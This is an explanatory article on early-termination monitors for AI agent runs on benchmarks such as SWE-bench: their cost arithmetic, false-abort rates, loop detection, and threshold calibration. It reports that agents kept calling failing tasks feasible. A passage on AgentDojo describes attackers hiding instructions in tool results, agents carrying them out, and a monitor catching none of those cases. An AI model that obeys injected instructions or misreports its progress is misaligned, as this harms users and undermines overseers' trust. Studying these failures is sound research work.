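# Stopping AI agent runs early: the compute it saves and the bias it introduces

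## Why would anyone stop an agent's run before it ends?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web, and using each result to choose its next action. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of checking the result. Early termination means ending an attempt at a task before the agent finishes or reaches its normal limit, usually because the attempt looks likely to fail. The purpose is to save money, since agents take many steps per task, later steps tend to cost more than early ones, and a good part of the total is spent on attempts that fail.

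### Runs, steps and scores

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task (papers also say "trajectory", "rollout" or "episode"). Each step in a run is one action by the agent and whatever the environment returns, such as an edit and the error message that follows. The part of a run that has happened so far is its prefix. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and passes results from the environment back to it. The same model can perform quite differently in two scaffolds, so a benchmark score measures the model and scaffold together.

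Much of the research on early termination uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from real GitHub issues in 12 Python projects. The agent gets the code and a description of the problem and has to produce a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the patch and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) write the result as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it is available only after the run ends. An agent that spends 90 steps getting close to a solution scores 0, the same as one that gives up at step 5, but uses far more compute.

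### Why the late steps cost the most

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at each step a typical scaffold sends it the whole history again. *Agentic Context Management* works out what this does to the bill. Let each step add about $t$ tokens (a token is a fragment of text, and providers charge by the token). At step $k$ the model reads roughly $kt$ tokens, so over $n$ steps, by the derivation in *Agentic Context Management* (2026), it reads

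$$t + 2t + \dots + nt = t\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2} \approx \frac{t}{2}\,n^2.$$

If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the context, a 50-step run processes 2.55 million input tokens in total and a 100-step run processes 10.1 million, about four times as many. Stopping the 100-step run halfway therefore avoids about three quarters of its input tokens.

Total reading grows with the square of the number of steps only under some scaffolds. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives the same quadratic growth for an agent that receives its full history, but also describes a design that replaces old messages with short fixed-length records, so the prompt grows slowly. If a scaffold keeps the prompt at a constant size, total reading grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

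Providers also offer a steep discount on text that they have recently processed and cached. This lowers the curve without straightening it. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, broke down the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and found that rereading cached history was the largest item in dollars in every phase of the work, even though each output token costs many times more than a cached one. (They call the growth of input tokens "exponential", but the arithmetic above gives a square.)

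Failed runs are often longer than successful ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared coding agents on bugs that need changes in several places and found that failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones, depending on the agent. For one agent, Gemini-cli, failures accounted for 87.7% of total spending. Bai and colleagues ran eight models and compared the 230 tasks that every model solved with the 100 that none solved. Models generally used more tokens on the unsolved tasks. GPT-5 used less than half a million more, and Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more.

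Difficulty must explain part of that gap, since hard tasks both take longer and fail more often. But Bai and colleagues also compared four runs of the same model on the same task. Accuracy rose modestly from the run that used the least compute to the next and then levelled off, while the runs that used more compute showed many more repeated views and edits of the same files. So a long run is a reason for suspicion, though not a very strong one, because plenty of long runs pass.

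### What one pass over a benchmark costs

*The OpenHands Index*, by Michelini and Neubig, describes a leaderboard of the same name that tracks cost and running time as well as accuracy on five kinds of software task. Shi and colleagues took the following prices from the leaderboard in June 2026. Each price is for one pass, meaning one run per task, with the OpenHands scaffold. The leaderboard data for the last price column are labeled only "Claude 5".

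| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 |
| GAIA | 165 | $297 | $122 | $1,305 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $935 | $760 | $715 |
| SWT-bench | 500 | $810 | $460 | $735 |
| Commit0 | 54 | $64 | $300 | $674 |

SWE-bench Verified is cheap, at $1.43 to $1.87 per task. Commit0 costs more than $12 per task with the most expensive model and just over $1 with the cheapest. The models' ranking by cost also changes between benchmarks, so a model's cost on one benchmark is a weak predictor of its cost on another.

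The share of the cost that goes to failed runs depends on how hard the benchmark is. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), one pass of Claude Opus 4.8 over 82 difficult tasks cost $269 in one scaffold and $293 in another, with pass rates of 20.7% and 15.9%. Even in the better case, 65 of the 82 runs failed. A perfect predictor of failure could have stopped many runs early there, but far fewer on a benchmark where the agent passes 90% of the tasks.

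Teams also usually have to test an agent more than once, because the outcome of a single run is partly luck and each change to a prompt or scaffold requires a new test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a standardised comparison of 9 models on 9 benchmarks, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs. Running everything eight times to measure the agents' reliability would cost roughly $320,000.

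### A run that goes in circles

In an invented example, an agent has up to 100 steps to fix a program that rejects 29 February as a date. It spends eight steps reading code and writing a test that reproduces the bug. At step 9 it edits the validation function, and at step 10 the test fails. It keeps making nearly the same edit and rerunning the test, and by step 20 it has received the same error six times. The cause is a second copy of the function, in a file the agent has not opened.

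A monitor reads the prefix and scores how likely the run is to fail. It can be a hand-written rule, a small trained classifier or another language model. A rule such as "stop after three identical errors" would have stopped this run at step 14, and most runs like it would have failed anyway. But suppose that at step 27 the agent would have searched for the function's name, found the second copy and fixed it. Then the stop was a false abort, which means it ended a run that would have succeeded.

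Once someone stops a live run, nobody can find out how it would have ended. Researchers therefore usually test monitors on completed runs. For example, in *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) replay complete runs, note where the monitor would have stepped in, and compare its decision with the run's actual result.

Now suppose that 100 finished runs contain 60 successes and 40 failures, and that the monitor would have stopped 3 of the successes and 20 of the failures. Three rates describe it:

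- The false-abort rate is the share of would-be successes that the monitor stops: 3 of 60, or 5%.
- The catch rate is the share of would-be failures that it stops: 20 of 40, or 50%.
- Coverage is the share of all runs that it stops: 23 of 100, or 23%.

A false-abort rate of 5% means that 5% of the runs that would have succeeded are stopped. The share of stops that are mistakes can be higher, and here it is 3 of 23, or 13%. If the agent succeeded 95 times in 100 and the two error rates stayed the same, most of the stops would be mistakes, because there would be so few failures to catch.

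The names vary from paper to paper. Liang and colleagues call the false-abort rate the "false-kill rate" and the catch rate "failure capture". Papers also use "recall" in two opposite senses. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, mean the share of failing runs that the monitor catches. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, mean the share of eventual successes that the monitor leaves running. The monitor in the example has a recall of 50% by Wang's definition and 95% by Ruan's. A recall of 90% in Wang's sense means that the monitor saves compute on most failing runs, while in Ruan's sense it means that the false-abort rate is at most 10%.

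### What happens after the stop

Stopping a run saves its remaining steps, but somebody still has to decide what to do about the missing result.

One option is to record a stopped run as a failure. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) does this and counts the stopped runs that would have succeeded. In the example, this would lower the measured success rate from 60% to 57%.

Another option is to record the predicted outcome, also called the imputed outcome, as Shi and colleagues do. If the monitor predicts only failure, this is the same as recording every stopped run as a failure. If the monitor can also stop a run because success looks certain, for example when the agent has made the correct edit and is only rerunning tests, the record contains both predicted successes and predicted failures, and either can be wrong.

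The remaining choice is to restart the run. Wang and colleagues give the same model a fresh attempt without the old conversation, and offer it the edits from the stopped run as an optional patch. If each of the 23 stopped runs in the example got a second attempt and 7 of those attempts succeeded, the final success rate would be 64%, higher than with no monitor. That rate describes the agent together with the restart system. The agent's chance of success in one attempt, which benchmarks call pass@1, is still 60%.

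All of this concerns stopping within a run. An evaluator can also stop across repeated attempts. For example, an evaluator who planned eight runs of a task might see the first five fail and skip the last three. Every recorded result then comes from a completed run, but the number of results depends on the early outcomes. Stopping within a run keeps the planned number of attempts but replaces some results with a guess or an automatic zero. Using both methods can therefore introduce both kinds of error.

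### Limits were there already

An ordinary step or token limit also stops runs early, acting as a very crude monitor that tracks only the count. Wang and colleagues limit each run to 100 steps, following SWE-bench leaderboard practice. Ruan and colleagues allow 20 rounds in a text-based crafting game and 10 in a simulated web shop. In the question-answering tests of Pham and colleagues, an agent without an answer after 10 steps must give one in an eleventh. Liang and colleagues point out that a cap on steps or spending can cut off a run that would eventually have passed.

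The "full run" that a monitor shortens usually has a limit already, so the "true" success rate is the rate of success within that limit. A monitor differs from a limit because evaluators can state a limit in advance as part of the task and apply it equally to every agent. A trained monitor stops some runs at step 15 and lets others continue until step 100, based on patterns that may fit one agent better than another.

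The idea that giving up early can be worthwhile is older than language models. In the 1990s, computer scientists studied randomised solvers, programs that search for a solution partly by chance and may take a second or a day on the same problem. They worked out when to stop a slow run and start again with new random choices. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of stopping language-model agents, using simulated households and text games. It tried an instruction that let the agent end its own run, and a separate check by the same underlying model after each step.

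The results depended heavily on the model. With Llama 3.1 70B on household tasks, the separate check cut the average run from 19.0 steps to 13.4 and the success rate from 76.1% to 70.2%. With the much smaller 8B version in a grid world, it cut the average run from 27.1 steps to 6.6 and the success rate from 41.1% to 16.1%. The trained monitors by Pham, Ruan, Wang, Shi, Liang and their colleagues all came later, in 2026.

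### Evaluators and deployers

Whether a given monitor is any good depends on what its user wants. A deployer, who runs agents to get work done, wants cheap successes. Liang and colleagues express this as the cost per retained solve:

$$\frac{\text{cost of the steps taken} + \text{cost of monitoring}}{\text{number of successes that survive}}.$$

Besides saving money, stopping a run early can limit heat and battery use. Pham and colleagues study agents on people's own laptops, where one coding task of about ten minutes repeatedly drove the graphics chip above 40 watts and heated it to nearly 95°C. For the laptop's owner, a cooler machine and longer battery life may be worth occasionally stopping a run that would have succeeded.

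An evaluator wants to measure an agent's true success rate, and giving up some successes to lower costs can ruin that measurement. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 144 of 213 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a costlier benchmark. Their monitor lowered the cost per retained solve by 24.2% but kept only 104 of the 144 successes (72.2%). A deployer with a long queue of bugs might gladly accept that trade if it doesn't much matter which ones get fixed. An evaluator who recorded the stopped runs as failures would report a success rate of 49% for an agent whose real rate is 68%.

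Evaluators can predict a run's outcome more easily than deployers can. They often have the reference solution to each task and earlier runs by other agents on the same tasks, while a deployer usually has a new task with no reference solution. Shi and colleagues train their monitor on both reference solutions and earlier runs when available.

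## How can one tell from a partial run that it will fail?

The simplest monitors are hand-written rules about repetition and delay. More elaborate ones use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, the text of its recent steps, or the agent's own forecast of whether it can finish. Most are only moderately accurate early in a run, and some of that accuracy may come from detecting hard tasks rather than failing runs.

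### Loops and stalls

Most agent software already has some crude rule of this kind. The agent frameworks LangChain, AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI all offer a cap on steps or a similar limit, according to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 to 50 steps as a typical cap. It also recommends checking for stalls, meaning three identical outputs or file states in a row, or edits that keep shrinking towards zero.

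Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a loop more exactly. If $a_t$ is the agent's tool call at step $t$, including its arguments, and $o_t$ is the result, then step $t$ is a repeat when

$$(a_t, o_t) = (a_i, o_i) \quad \text{for some earlier step } i.$$

By this definition, a run is looping if it repeats even one call and gets the same result. The OpenHands scaffold instead requires the same action to return the same result four times in a row.

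Looping runs fail more often than other runs. On CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks need long series of tool calls, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of other runs, averaged over six models. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 48% and 12%. Even so, a monitor that stopped Gemini at its first repeat would have stopped slightly more successes than failures.

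How often an agent loops also depends on its scaffold. Many scaffolds summarise the older part of a long history to save tokens. With these summaries, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that contained a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories and sampled the model's next action with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it. So an agent can loop because the scaffold has dropped a record it needed, and a rule tuned on one scaffold may work poorly on another.

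Loops also seem to be partly a symptom of failure rather than its cause. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid repeating itself, which cut the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7. The success rate barely changed (25.1% to 25.9%), so most of the looping runs would apparently have failed anyway. The same training raised the success rate of the 14B and 32B versions by about 7 percentage points.

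Other rules detect repetition in the agent's calls or reasoning. In a set of agent safety tests, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a run as repetitive if the agent makes the same call three or more turns in a row. This happened in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. A separate rule flags stalled reasoning when two consecutive passages of the agent's thinking are more than 75% alike. In one flagged sample, the agent kept saying it was giving up, and was still saying so at turn 71.

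### When repetition is legitimate

An agent that repeats an action isn't necessarily stuck. After editing a function, for example, it should rerun the tests with exactly the same call as before. Even if the same error comes back, the agent has learned that the edit didn't work. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) therefore counts how often the agent takes an action in the same state, where the state consists of visible facts such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and which actions are available. The state leaves out the step number and the history because both change even in a loop.

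Three possible rules treat some common situations differently:

| What the agent does | Same call | Same call, same result | Same call, same state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a missing file again | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Reruns tests after an edit, same error | flagged | flagged | not flagged |
| Reruns tests after an edit, new error | flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
| Asks again whether a slow job is done | flagged | flagged | flagged |

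A rule based only on repeated calls is often wrong, because 29.9% of the calls that the untrained Qwen3-8B repeated returned something new. But a rule that requires the state to be unchanged can miss failing runs. It would never have stopped the agent in the 29 February example, which altered the file slightly between test runs.

Polling is a harder case. An agent that starts a 20-minute build and checks it every minute may see the status "running" 19 times. Nothing visible changes, so all three rules flag the run, even though the agent is behaving sensibly. An evaluator can exempt commands that check on a job, or give the agent a tool that waits until the job ends, which removes the repeated checks from the run.

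Long streaks without an edit are also ambiguous, since an agent may have to read a dozen files before it understands an unfamiliar program. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose scaffold originally had a step cap and a counter of consecutive reads. The counter reacted late, and to any repeated use of the same type of tool, whatever the arguments. The developers added a rule that compares both the tool and its arguments, which catches a stuck agent within three repetitions.

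### Why the step count is the baseline to beat

Papers usually measure prediction by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because failed runs tend to be longer, a monitor can appear accurate just by raising its failure score as a run goes on.

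Suppose every success takes 14 steps and every failure takes 29, and a monitor checks each run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on. Each success then yields four checks and each failure nine. Let the failure score be simply the step number. Five of a failure's nine checks come after step 14 and outrank every check of a success. The other four do no better than chance. Over all checks, the AUC is

$$\frac{5}{9}\times 1 + \frac{4}{9}\times 0.5 \approx 0.78.$$

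This monitor does not use the text of the runs. It gives every run the same score at any given step, so its AUC at that step is exactly 0.5.

The step count can still be useful. In this example, stopping all runs after step 14 would lose no successes, but a lower step limit would do that without a monitor. A monitor is worth having if it saves more than the limit would. Pham and colleagues ran a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-30B with a limit of 100 steps. It solved 94 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and no successful run went past step 60. They therefore left all energy use after step 60 out of their results, since counting it would have inflated the monitor's savings.

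Liang and colleagues control for elapsed effort in another way. They sort the checks into four groups by how much the run has cost so far, compute the AUC within each group, and average the four. By this measure the step count alone scores 0.471 to 0.528, while their trained monitors score 0.561 to 0.622. The step count's low score is expected, because runs that have cost similar amounts have usually taken similar numbers of steps. The comparison shows that the trained monitors detect something besides elapsed effort, but to find out whether they save more than a well-chosen step limit, one would have to compare the two as stopping rules that lose the same share of successes.

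### AgentStop: the model's own uncertainty

On a laptop, a large monitor could use up the energy it was meant to save, so AgentStop, the monitor of Pham and colleagues, relies on numbers that the model produces anyway. When a language model writes a token, it gives that token a probability, and a low probability means that other continuations also looked plausible. For each step, AgentStop records:

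- the ten lowest token probabilities
- the number of tokens the agent wrote
- the overlap with the previous step, measured as the longest sequence of tokens the two have in common, divided by the length of the previous step

Low probabilities may mean that the model is unsure, long outputs may mean that it is struggling, and high overlap may mean that it is repeating itself. The predictor is a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. Pham and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each combination of agent, task set and step. The predictor for step 5, for example, uses the records of steps 1 to 5 and runs once, right after step 5. A prediction uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours, whereas a failed coding run used about 3,000 milliwatt-hours.

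The savings are measured in wasted energy, which is the energy spent on failed runs. It also includes the energy spent on runs that AgentStop stops but that would have succeeded, and the energy AgentStop itself uses. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require several documents, stopping at step 5 cut wasted energy by more than 20%. On the simpler questions of SimpleQA, stopping at step 3 or 4 cut it by 25%. On SWE-bench Verified, stopping at step 5 cut it by 18% to 19%. In each case the agent lost less than 5% of its successes.

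These savings come from rather weak predictions, with an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7. The coding agent used more than half of its energy in its first ten steps, so even a weak signal at step 5 was worth acting on. On FRAMES, however, aggressive thresholds at steps 4 and 5 reduced the savings, because they stopped runs that would have succeeded and wasted the energy already spent on them.

With the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, AgentStop did no better than chance. The lowest token probabilities of the 30B model were clearly lower in failed runs, especially at steps 2 to 5, but those of the small model looked much the same in failures and successes. Pham and colleagues suspect that more capable models express their confidence more clearly. In any case, nobody can assume that this signal carries over to a new model. It also requires access to token probabilities, which a user of a commercial model may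 not have. (The monitor of Ruan and colleagues needs even deeper access, since it reads the model's internal activations.)

### StopLoss: a small model that reads recent steps

StopLoss, the monitor of Liang and colleagues, uses only the text of the run, so it can watch commercial models as well. Its training data are completed runs by two GPT-5.6 models on 4,867 programming tasks, which Liang and colleagues cut into 61,315 windows. A window contains the step number and the last three steps, with long commands and outputs shortened. The final result of the run determines the label of each window:

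- ABORT for every window of a failed run
- DELIVER for windows at the last two steps of a successful run
- CONTINUE for all earlier windows of a successful run

These labels are crude, since a window from step 3 of a failed run is labeled ABORT even if the agent had done nothing wrong by then. But harmless windows appear in both successful and failed runs, while windows that show the agent in trouble appear mostly in failed ones. A model trained to predict the labels therefore learns roughly how often runs with each kind of window fail.

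Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The monitor doesn't have to write anything. It reads the window once, and the failure score is the weight it gives to ABORT among the three possible answers:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{ABORT}}}}{e^{z_{\text{CONTINUE}}} + e^{z_{\text{DELIVER}}} + e^{z_{\text{ABORT}}}},$$

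where $z$ is the model's raw score for the first token of each answer. The main version averages the scores of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, trained with different random seeds. It checks a run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and stops it the first time the score reaches a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, Liang and colleagues noted the highest score in each of a set of successful runs and chose a value that would have stopped at most 5% of them.

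There is some signal of failure as early as step 5. With one score per run at that step, the AUC on runs by GPT-5.6 Luna was 0.642 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.645 on SWE-bench Pro. Without the training, the same model's AUCs were 0.494 and 0.450. All these scores come from the same step, so the step count can't explain the difference.

Three runs on SWE-bench Verified show what StopLoss reacts to. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the agent was still investigating nested sums at step 17, and StopLoss would have correctly stopped the run, saving $0.225 of its $0.306 cost. In a task from scikit-learn, the agent repeatedly tried to recover a broken terminal. The failure score rose to 0.955 at step 20, but the full run passed, so this was a false abort. In another SymPy task, the score never went above 0.550 because the agent's own tests passed and it was ready to finish, but the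 patch failed the hidden tests. A monitor that relies on signs of trouble will miss this kind of failure, because an agent that is confidently wrong shows few such signs.

An alternative is to ask a large general-purpose model whether the run is likely to fail. Liang and colleagues gave six such judges the same windows. A StopLoss check costs about $0.00024, and a check by the GPT judges costs 9 to 74 times as much. The table compares StopLoss with one of the strongest judges in each of three settings. The last column shows the change in cost per retained solve, relative to letting every run finish.

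| Benchmark and agent | Monitor | AUC | Monitoring cost | Successes kept | Failures caught | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 0.622 | $0.44 | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.633 | $33.20 | 91.8% | 20.2% | +116.8% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 0.561 | $0.44 | 100.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.747 | $127.13 | 95.7% | 32.3% | +34.7% |
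| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 0.579 | $0.30 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.695 | $34.59 | 95.3% | 31.1% | −26.5% |

The 425 Luna runs on Verified cost $28.44 in total, less than GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on them. Judges make more sense when runs are expensive. On Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5 as the judge saved nearly as much per solve as StopLoss, while keeping more successes and catching more failures.

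StopLoss is cheap, but on Verified it hardly does anything. It caught 5% of the failures by GPT-5.6 Luna and none of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its lower AUC on Claude's runs suggests that signs of failure in GPT runs carry over only partly to another family of models. (Wang and colleagues train a similar small text monitor, but their training also uses test results for unfinished patches.)

### BAGEN: the agent's own forecast

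In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can tell that it will not finish. They recorded complete runs, then showed each prefix to the same model, along with the number of tokens used so far. They asked the model to give a range for the tokens still needed or to answer "impossible". They tested five models in four settings: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a search task called Search-R1, SWE-bench, and Warehouse, a simulated supply business with limits on time, storage and spending.

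"Impossible" here means that the agent cannot finish within a given budget, so a run that would reach the right answer after the budget runs out counts as a failure. StopLoss, however, counts a successful run as a success even if it uses a lot of compute.

On average, stopping each run at the evaluator's first "impossible" forecast saves between 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs, and lowers the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings varied widely by setting. They were 42% to 91% on Warehouse, 7% to 51% on SWE-bench, and close to zero for most models on Search-R1, where runs are short. Warehouse has no natural pass mark, so Lin and colleagues chose targets and budgets that made half of the runs fail. Warehouse also produced 545 of the 562 wrong "impossible" forecasts.

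The published figures make early stopping look better than it would be in practice. The savings don't subtract the tokens needed to get the forecasts, and the false-abort rates, 2.2% to 6.6%, are shares of prefixes, not runs. A run has many prefixes and one wrong forecast is enough to stop it, so the share of successful runs lost can be considerably higher.

The agents were persistently optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, they underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, after using 60% of the budget, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time, and they became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. The small Llama model in Lu and colleagues' study instead stopped far too readily. The direction of the bias probably depends on the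 model and on how one asks it.

On Warehouse, Lin and colleagues also compared the agents' forecasts with a simple extrapolation from average use per step. The agents' forecasts of storage space were more accurate than the extrapolation in most cases, but their forecasts of cost were often no better.

Training can make a model's yes-or-no forecasts much more accurate. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's forecast accuracy on Sokoban from 25.5% to about 90%, in a test where half the cases were feasible. But models trained on one task scored only 17% to 36% as high when tested on another.

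### ATROPOS: agreement between attempts

Some agents make several attempts at a task and take a majority vote. *ATROPOS* (Kim and Yoo, 2026) describes a way to predict whether the vote will be right while the attempts are still running. The method merges the attempts into a graph in which each node is a distinct tool call and each link shows how often one call followed another. Most attempts tend to pass through the same few calls when the agent is on the right track, and to follow different paths when it is lost. A graph neural network learns to tell the two patterns apart.

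In the best case, with five attempts by a bug-locating agent that used GPT-4, ATROPOS's predictions were 85% accurate at the halfway point. Always guessing the more common result would have been right 59% of the time. Failure is harder to predict early if all attempts start the same way. Another agent, for example, is instructed to begin with a particular call, so its first steps reveal almost nothing. ATROPOS also predicted poorly with Llama-3-8B, which made malformed calls whether or not it ended up with the right answer.

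This method predicts the pooled result of several attempts, so it can show that a task is going badly, but not which attempts would have succeeded. That is a drawback for an evaluator who wants to know pass@1.

### How late the evidence appears

Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, looked at where signs of failure appear in failed runs. They gave complete failed runs and dialogues from five datasets to three large models, which rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns got a high rating, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. The models had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased their ratings, but human ratings of 50 runs showed the same pattern.

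Training methods that label every part of a failed run as a failure have a problem, since most of those parts contain little evidence that the run will fail. Baidya and colleagues also train only on final results, but their model learns how much weight to give each turn, and a second component estimates those weights during the run. They combine this signal with an ordinary prediction from the whole run so far, which reacts earlier but is less accurate. At the most accurate threshold, the combination raised accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% on customer-support dialogues and from 74.8% to 76.8% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that involve everyday apps. Asking GPT-5.2 cost 1,103 to 3,749 times as much as a decision by their complete monitor.

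### Hard tasks and bad runs

AgentStop and StopLoss can partly predict failure at step 5, which is odd if clear evidence usually appears after the middle of a run. The early steps may contain weak evidence that the raters didn't consider important, and the benchmarks are different. The monitors may also be detecting, in part, that a task is hard.

Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10%. A monitor recognises the hard tasks from the names of the files and gives them a high failure score, whatever the agent does. Then 90% of failures come from hard tasks and 90% of successes from easy ones, and the AUC is

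$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90.$$

That would beat every monitor in the table above, and a comparison at a fixed step would not reveal the problem. Yet its AUC among runs of the same task would be 0.5, because it has no information about how a run is going. StopLoss never sees the task description, but file names and error messages in the last three steps can still identify the task. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the length of an agent's output may reflect the difficulty of the task. Agreement between attempts, the signal in ATROPOS, probably reflects difficulty too.

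A monitor trained on earlier agents' runs may learn which tasks are hard and predict failure on those tasks. This matters little to a deployer, since a run on a hard task is likely to fail. It matters a great deal to evaluators, who often want to know whether a new agent can solve tasks that defeated earlier ones, because the monitor will tend to stop the new agent on those tasks.

One way to check whether a monitor uses the agent's behaviour, and not just the task's difficulty, is to train a second predictor on the task description alone. If the monitor does no better than this predictor at step 5, it probably isn't using the agent's behaviour. A stricter test takes many runs of the same task by the same agent, some successful and some not, and checks whether the monitor rates the failed runs as more likely to fail. Liang and colleagues had only one run per task for each agent, as did Pham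 and colleagues in their coding tests, so their results cannot separate the effect of task difficulty from that of the agent's behaviour. *PrefixGuard* (2026) includes an example of runs that begin with the same steps, then diverge and end differently. A monitor that uses only the steps so far cannot tell such runs apart until they diverge.

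## How is the stopping threshold set, and what can it guarantee?

An evaluator has to decide how high a monitor's score may go before the run stops. Evaluators usually take completed runs that succeeded and choose a threshold that would have stopped few of them. With enough of these runs, they can put an upper limit on the false-abort rate, the share of successful runs that would be stopped, such as "at most 5%, with 95% confidence". The limit has to cover all the checks in a run together, and it holds only for runs like those in the sample.

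### How small risks add up

Ruan and colleagues point out that two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs may together pass anywhere from 96% to 98% of them, and that the separate pass rates don't determine where in that range the result lies. For example, if each check would stop 2 out of 100 successful runs, 98 runs pass both checks if they stop the same 2, and 96 pass if they stop different ones.

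The range widens with more checks. If each of $n$ checks stops a share $p$ of successful runs, and the checks err independently, the false-abort rate for the whole run is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that with $p$ = 5%, this comes to 22.6% over 5 checks, 40.1% over 10 and 64.2% over 20. If the checks always err on the same runs, the rate stays at 5%. Real monitors probably fall in between, since consecutive prefixes share most of their text.

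One remedy is to calibrate on whole runs. With a fixed threshold, a run passes every check exactly when its highest score is at or below the threshold, so an evaluator can record the highest score of each successful run and choose the threshold from those scores. StopLoss and *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) both do this.

Wang and colleagues also count false aborts over whole runs, but their monitor stops a run only after several alarms, either in total or in a row. They tried many combinations of settings and kept the one that caught the most failures within a target false-abort rate. With a target of 5%, their published figures for Qwen3.6-27B imply an actual rate of about 4.8%. The match is close partly because they chose the settings using predictions for the test runs, although a check that used separate tasks for choosing and testing the settings gave nearly the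 same results. This procedure estimates the false-abort rate but doesn't guarantee a limit on it for new runs.

### Allowing for luck in the sample

Suppose an evaluator has 100 successful runs and picks the threshold that 5 of them exceed. The false-abort rate on new runs should be around 5%, but it could easily be 7% if the sampled runs had unusually low scores. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) distinguish two guarantees for a threshold. One is that the error rate stays below a chosen limit on average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn. The other is that it stays below the limit with high probability for the sample actually drawn.

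Ruan and colleagues compared the two kinds of threshold using a single check meant to let 95% of the runs that would succeed continue. Thresholds set to meet that target only on average let 93.3%, 94.0% and 95.4% of them continue across three models. Thresholds set to meet it with high probability let 96.6% to 97.7% continue, but saved less compute.

To get the stronger promise, they use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. If $k$ of $n$ successful runs survive a candidate threshold, the lower bound on the true survival rate is the value $p$ for which

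$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(n,p)\ge k]=0.05.$$

If the true survival rate were below $p$, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. One of Gao's tests used 100 calibration cases. A threshold that raised false alarms in 4 of them had an upper bound of 8.9% on its false-alarm rate, and one that raised a single false alarm had an upper bound of 4.7%. So with 100 successful runs, an evaluator who wants to limit the false-alarm rate to 10% can accept at most 4 false aborts in the sample, and one who wants a limit of 5% can accept only 1.

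A monitor can catch very little under a strict limit, even if its AUC is high. Gao tested alarms on AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the results of an agent's tools. One monitor predicted whether the agent would carry out the hidden instructions with an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% limit, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. The AUC averages over all pairs of runs, whereas a strict threshold depends only on the few highest scores.

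### The probe cascade

Ruan and colleagues' monitor reads the agent's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability of failure. Each of the first six rounds has its own probe, which reads one layer of the network at the last token of the agent's action.

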